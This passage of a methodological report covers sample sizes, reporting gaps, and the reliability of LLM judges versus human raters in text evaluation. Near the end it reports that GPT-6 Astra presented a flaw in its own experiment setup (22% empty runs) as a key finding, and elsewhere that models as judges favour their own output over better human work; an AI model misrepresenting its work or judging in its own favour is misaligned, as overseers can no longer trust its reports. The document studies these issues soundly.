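More than half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured, and for 311 of the 478 evaluations they didn't give the question that raters answered. Howcroft and colleagues therefore often had to guess what a paper had measured, and in their last test the chance-corrected agreement between their guesses was low, between 0.12 and 0.25. This makes the exact counts of 71 and 15 uncertain, but it also shows how hard it is to tell from a paper what its raters were judging.

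### How many comparisons are enough?

Even a perfect repetition will give a somewhat different win rate, because it uses a new sample of judgements. For n independent comparisons with a win rate of p, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a fine-tuned model wins 55% of 100 comparisons with its base model, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points. The true win rate could be from about 45% to 65%, so the base model might be better. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin is 3.1 points and the range is about 52% to 58%, which excludes a tie.

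Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. If the true win rate is 55%, 100 comparisons have about a 17% chance of producing a statistically significant result, and 1,000 have about an 89% chance. Reaching 80% power, a common target, takes roughly 780 comparisons.

Low statistical power also makes published results look better than they are. With 100 comparisons, a win rate must reach about 60% to be significant. If the better model's true win rate is 55%, every significant result in its favour overstates its advantage, and a careful repetition will usually find a smaller one.

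These calculations assume that each comparison is independent. Ten ratings of one pair of texts are not, because all ten raters see the same strengths and weaknesses. If one model happened to write an unusually good story, most of the ten will choose it, and their votes mainly confirm a fact about that story. A standard formula estimates how many independent comparisons the ratings are worth:

effective number = total ratings / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

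Here k is the number of ratings per pair and c is the correlation between two raters' choices on the same pair. With 100 pairs, ten ratings each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to 1,000 / 2.8, or about 357, independent comparisons. The margin of error on a 55% win rate is then 5.2 points, instead of the 3.1 points it would be if all 1,000 ratings were independent. If all ten raters always agreed, the ratings would be equivalent to only 100 independent comparisons.

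The same problem arises when one person rates many texts. Someone who likes long sentences will favour them every time, so cancelling out that preference takes more raters rather than more texts. The experiment on scientific definitions used 300 definitions but only two raters. A few very active workers can similarly skew a large crowd's ratings, as when crowd workers' average scores for the same stories changed from day to day.

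### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Human evaluations are still poorly reported. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts, looking for 20 details about each evaluation. The median paper gave seven. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none included an advance calculation of the sample size needed. The median sample was 170. If those were independent comparisons, they would detect a true win rate of 55% only about a quarter of the time.

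Even careful researchers make reporting errors. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph describing their own method as an example to follow. In it they report 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, but in their methods section they report 81%.

The evidence strongly supports publishing the texts, exact questions, definitions and anonymised ratings with the paper, since most authors could not or did not supply missing details later. Raw ratings also let others find errors. Thomson and colleagues cite a review of medical trials submitted to one journal, which found flaws in 44% of the trials with data on individual patients and 2% of those without. The arithmetic is the reason to plan the sample size and to report the numbers of texts and raters separately.

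There is weaker support for using more raters, asking them for comparisons and giving them fewer answer options. In the 26 experiments, all three were associated with results that repeated more closely, but the experiments also differed in their texts, tasks and systems, so something else could be the cause.

Other advice rests mainly on common sense. Thomson and colleagues recommend running a small pilot, having a second person check the code, and registering in advance the rules for excluding raters. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose automating as much of the procedure as is practical. These steps would probably have caught several of the errors in the six experiments. None of the repetitions tested whether evaluations that follow this advice give more repeatable results.

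## Language models as raters

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of a person. Several of the earlier experiments used one. In the work on steered emotions, for example, GPT-4o scored most of the texts.

### How an LLM judge works

A researcher sends the model a prompt with instructions, the text to rate and the answer format. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, listed five criteria, such as correctness and clarity, and described each band of about 20 points. For a comparison, the prompt contains two texts and the model names the better one.

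Like a human rater, a language model judge may favour a text because of its position. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order swapped, and count a win only if the judge picks the same text both times and a tie otherwise. This cancels the bias in the overall result, but the pairs on which the judge switches give no information about which text is better. If there are many such pairs, the judge is unreliable.

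Researchers can also average several runs of one model or the scores of several models. Averaging runs reduces random variation but not the mistakes a model makes every time. Adding a few texts with human ratings to the prompt may help more. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that four such examples improved the ratings of nearly all the models tested. For summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Telling models to reason step by step before answering made the results worse in 45% of cases.

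The main attractions of language models as raters are cost and speed. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 1,000 texts in 312 seconds for $0.35. At the rate that Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers, three ratings of each of 1,000 stories would cost $720, about 2,000 times as much, although the tasks differed and a stronger judge would cost more than Flash-Lite.

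A researcher who keeps a copy of an open model can also use the same judge again next year, but cannot reassemble the same crowd of human raters. This advantage is smaller for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company may change or withdraw it.

### Fourteen human coding tasks, repeated with models

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares language models with people on tasks from 14 published political science studies. In each task, a coder reads a text and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contains negative campaigning. The researchers drew 100 texts at random from each study. The paper's three authors, all PhD students, coded every text without discussing it. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, coded the same texts using the same written rules.

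People agreed much more on some tasks than on others, so the researchers divided the tasks into two groups of seven.

| | Tasks where people agreed more | Tasks where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between models and people, all but the oldest model (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matched one person when the other two people agreed | 89% | 81% |
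| Models matched one person when the other two people disagreed | 66% | 65% |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and they had trouble with the same texts. They also disagreed with each other more often on those texts. In the first group of tasks, two models drawn at random would differ 7.5% of the time on texts that all three people had coded alike, and 25% of the time on texts that the people had coded differently.

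Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement. For one task, judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse with the more detailed rules.

When a recent model and a careful but untrained person disagree about a yes-or-no question, these agreement figures give little reason to assume that the model is wrong. According to the paper, a trained team would probably agree more than its three coders did, which would set a higher standard for the models. The standard was very low on some tasks. When the coders judged whether a text used emotive rhetoric, their agreement was −0.02, slightly worse than guessing, so almost any model could match it. GPT-5.5 also helped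 write the coding rules, which may have favoured models, although the main results held for three studies with their original rules.

Even if a model agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, both the model and the people may be wrong. If each person chooses the correct one of two labels 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two people will agree on 68% of texts (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with each person on 68%, and a model that is always right will agree with each on 80%. A model can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another just by making fewer random mistakes, as may have happened in the second group of tasks. But agreement also rises when people and models all make the same mistake, such as taking a sarcastic remark literally, and the agreement coefficient doesn't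 distinguish this from greater accuracy.

The paper suggests using disagreement among models to find the texts that people should review. If some texts remain unclear after that review, researchers can report a range. Suppose that 30 of 100 texts are clearly negative campaigning, 55 clearly are not, and 15 could reasonably be classified either way. The share of negative campaigning is then between 30% and 45%, and a vote among raters or models will not make it more exact.

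### Where people agree, judges still make mistakes

Judging generated conversations is a different task from coding political texts, but it shows a similar pattern. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to write several hundred dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models then wrote their own versions of individual turns. Five people compared each version with the writer's turn and rated, among other things, how similar the content was on a scale from 1 to 5. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.33.

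All five raters agreed on about a quarter of the turns, and an LLM judge also did best on those.

| Votes for the most common human answer | Raters who gave that answer | Judge gave that answer (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 38% |
| All five | 100% | 63% |

As the raters agree more with each other, the judge's score rises, but the gap between its score and theirs widens from 13 points to 37. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because each rater's own vote helped to decide the most common answer, and a sixth person would not have matched five unanimous raters every time. Even so, the judge gave a different answer in more than a third of the cases where all five raters agreed, and ambiguity can't explain those differences. A judge that only had to answer yes or no did better, with its score rising from 76% to 93%,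 although guessing also succeeds more often with two options than with five.

### Consistent scores and accurate scores

Tiwari's experiment tests separately whether a language model gives the same answer consistent scores and whether those scores agree with people's. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), both small enough to run locally, scored 300 short answers three times each. The answers were generated by a small version of GPT-2, and nine people also scored them.

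| | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score (0 to 100) | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Correlation with people, factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with people, writing tasks | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Llama was more consistent but less accurate. A judge can be consistent without being accurate, as a program that gave every answer a 50 would be. Repeated runs show only how much of a judge's error is random, and almost none of the error here was random.

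Tiwari gives a reliability coefficient of 0.996 for the average of the nine people's ratings. This coefficient can be high even when individuals disagree, but the correlation between pairs of raters also averaged 0.967, so the high coefficient was not just an effect of averaging.

An individual correlation of 0.996 is very unusual for ratings of writing and reasoning. The answers may have been easy to tell apart, because a tiny model probably gives many that are plainly useless and a few that are plainly right. The raters may also have been less independent than the paper describes, and it doesn't say who they were. Either way, the correlation describes only this panel's agreement on these answers. It doesn't show that the average rating is correct, and it can't be assumed to hold for answers by better models, which are harder to tell apart.

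### Length and a preference for its own work

Tiwari found little sign that Llama and Qwen, used as judges, share people's tendency to vote for longer answers, which they might have learned from training on human preferences. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.09 for Llama and −0.11 for Qwen, both weaker than the 0.16 for people. Adjusting for length changed Llama's correlation with people's judgements only from 0.275 to 0.265, and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364. But the longest answer had 365 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, so the experiment didn't test larger differences in length, such as a page against a few lines.

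A model's preference for its own output is harder to establish, because a model that rates its own text highly may be right, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. The research group Epoch AI had one in November 2026, having graded six recent models' work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met that standard on any task, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. The human work was better by Epoch's standard, so some of the disagreement could be about taste.

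Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce self-preference, and sometimes increased it, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. However, the effect was small in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, where Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. Judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. A judge's character did change its scores for identical stories, so two versions of one model may not be interchangeable as judges.

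A developer comparing its own model with a rival's should at least use a judge from a third company, though this doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Tiwari's experiment, scores from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above either model's correlation with people.

### A test for replacing a rater

Agreement figures don't show how much agreement is enough, but the alternative annotator test proposed by Calderon and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer to the narrower question of whether a model could replace a member of a human panel. The model and at least three people rate the same 50 to 100 texts. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's ratings or that person's are closer to the ratings of the remaining people.

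In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cara each say whether 100 stories are happy. With three raters and a yes-or-no question, the model beats Ana on a story if Ben and Cara both agree with the model and disagree with her. Ana beats the model if all three people agree and the model doesn't. On every other story, Ana and the model tie.

| Rater left out | Model closer to the other two | Rater closer to the other two | Equal | t |
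|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 10 | 75 | −3.0 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 80 | −2.2 |
| Cara | 4 | 10 | 86 | −1.1 |

Equal results count for both sides, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 90% of the stories, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 85%. The test then subtracts an allowance from the human figure, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. The last column comes from this formula:

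t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is the rater's figure minus the model's, ε is the allowance, s is the standard deviation of the difference across stories, and n is the number of stories. For Ana, with the allowance for crowd workers, t = (−0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05 = −3.0. A large negative value is good evidence that the model is at most 10 points worse than the rater.

A false success is more likely across three tests than in one, so the procedure requires stronger evidence than a single test would. The results for Ana and Ben are still significant, but the result for Cara is not. The model passes because it has to succeed against at least half of the raters, and it succeeded against two of the three.

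Because of the allowance, the model succeeded against Ben even though the two did equally well. With the 20-point allowance for experts, a model can pass even if it is clearly worse than the people it replaces. That may be acceptable when experts are expensive, but passing the test doesn't mean the model is better than they are.

The test also defines success as closeness to other raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed answer options, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer. A model would therefore lose points for noticing a factual error that most raters had missed. To test how well a model judges factual accuracy, researchers need carefully checked answers instead of a panel's first impressions.

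Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, at least one model passed the test on eight of them. Most of the models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, which fits the earlier evidence that people and programs mostly agree about plain sentiment. No model passed on expert ratings of machine-written summaries or expert comparisons of chatbot conversations, the two datasets closest to the evaluations developers most want to automate. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on the summaries, but none did on the conversations.

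All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones might do better, but more recent evidence is still mixed. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to the common case where different people rate different texts. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the ratings falls. About 100 texts are often enough for the test. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

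### The case for fixed metrics

An LLM judge's scores can change with the wording of the prompt or the language of the text. As an alternative, Alam and colleagues propose OmniScore, a family of small models that score a text from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. The models need no instructions and always give the same text the same scores. The researchers trained them on about 539,000 texts scored by GPT-4.1, then tested them on 8,617 texts in six languages, each scored by two people.

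| | Average error (points) | Within one point of people | Time per 1,000 texts | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniScore, 335 million parameters | 0.78 | 74% | 3.2 seconds | $0.03 |
| OmniScore, 32 million parameters | 0.80 | 73% | 0.3 seconds | $0.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 1.01 | 70% | 312 seconds | $0.35 |

The savings in time and money are clear, but the evidence of accuracy is much weaker than it looks. According to the paper's tables, the average human score was 4.33. A program that gave every text a 5 would be off by only 0.67 points on average, less than any model in the test. (The paper's prose gives lower human averages for most tasks, which would raise that error to about 0.88, still below Gemini's 1.01.) Yet the program couldn't tell a good text from a bad one. Correlation with human scores would show whether OmniScore can, but the main results don't include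 it.

OmniScore was also trained on a language model's scores, so it probably reproduces some of that model's preferences, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge. On summaries, Gemini's error was 0.91, compared with 1.09 for the 335-million-parameter version of OmniScore.

Subasic and colleagues provide better evidence for a simpler fixed metric, embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the two lists are. It correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings of content, compared with 0.40 for the best LLM judge. The task suited it, though, because people were rating how similar a turn was to a reference. Subasic and colleagues describe their LLM judges as reference-free, so the judges may not have seen that reference.

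A program that combined all these scores reached 0.63, only slightly better than embedding similarity alone, and it scored just 0.23 and 0.32 on two other sets of conversations. Subasic and colleagues got better results on new material with simpler ways of combining the scores.

### Choosing a measure for each task

A classifier or other fixed metric is the best choice for a narrow quality that people have already labelled in many texts of the same kind, such as whether a product review is positive. It is practical to run on every text, and its scores stay comparable from year to year. It should not be the only target for training, or be used on a new kind of text without a check, since the 2019 sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, gave near-perfect scores to nonsense.

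An LLM judge is more useful when the question needs some understanding of the text but clear written rules can settle most cases. It also suits early development, when a team has dozens of versions to compare, mainly wants to discard the bad ones, and can easily correct a wrong decision.

Researchers need human raters when they are measuring people's reactions. A language model may predict that 60% of readers will believe a news story or enjoy a poem, but only readers' actual responses can show whether the prediction is right. Questions of taste also need human raters, because researchers should report how opinions divide, and a model's single answer doesn't show that.

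Experts still need to check open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too low a limit on output length. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that read only the write-up could easily accept that finding. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. An average score therefore needs a stated threshold for acceptable work.

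For a large evaluation, the most practical choice is often a judge for all the texts and people for a random sample:

corrected result = judge's result on everything + (people's result − judge's result on the sample)

Suppose a judge prefers the fine-tuned model's text in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On a random sample of 300 pairs, the judge prefers it in 62% and people prefer it in 55%. The judge overstates the win rate by 7 points, so the corrected win rate for the full set is 53%.

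The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it may save less human work than hoped. The 300 human judgements alone would give a margin of error of 5.6 points. Adding the judge lowers this to about 5.1 points if it agrees with people on 80% of the sampled pairs, and to about 3.6 if it agrees on 90%. People alone would need to make more than 700 judgements to reach 3.6. Alam and colleagues cite research that found a similar limit, with only small savings when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

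The human-rated sample has to come from the same models and the same kind of text as the full set. A judge that scores one model 7 points too high may score another 2 points too low, particularly if the second belongs to the judge's own model family, so each new model needs a new human-rated sample.
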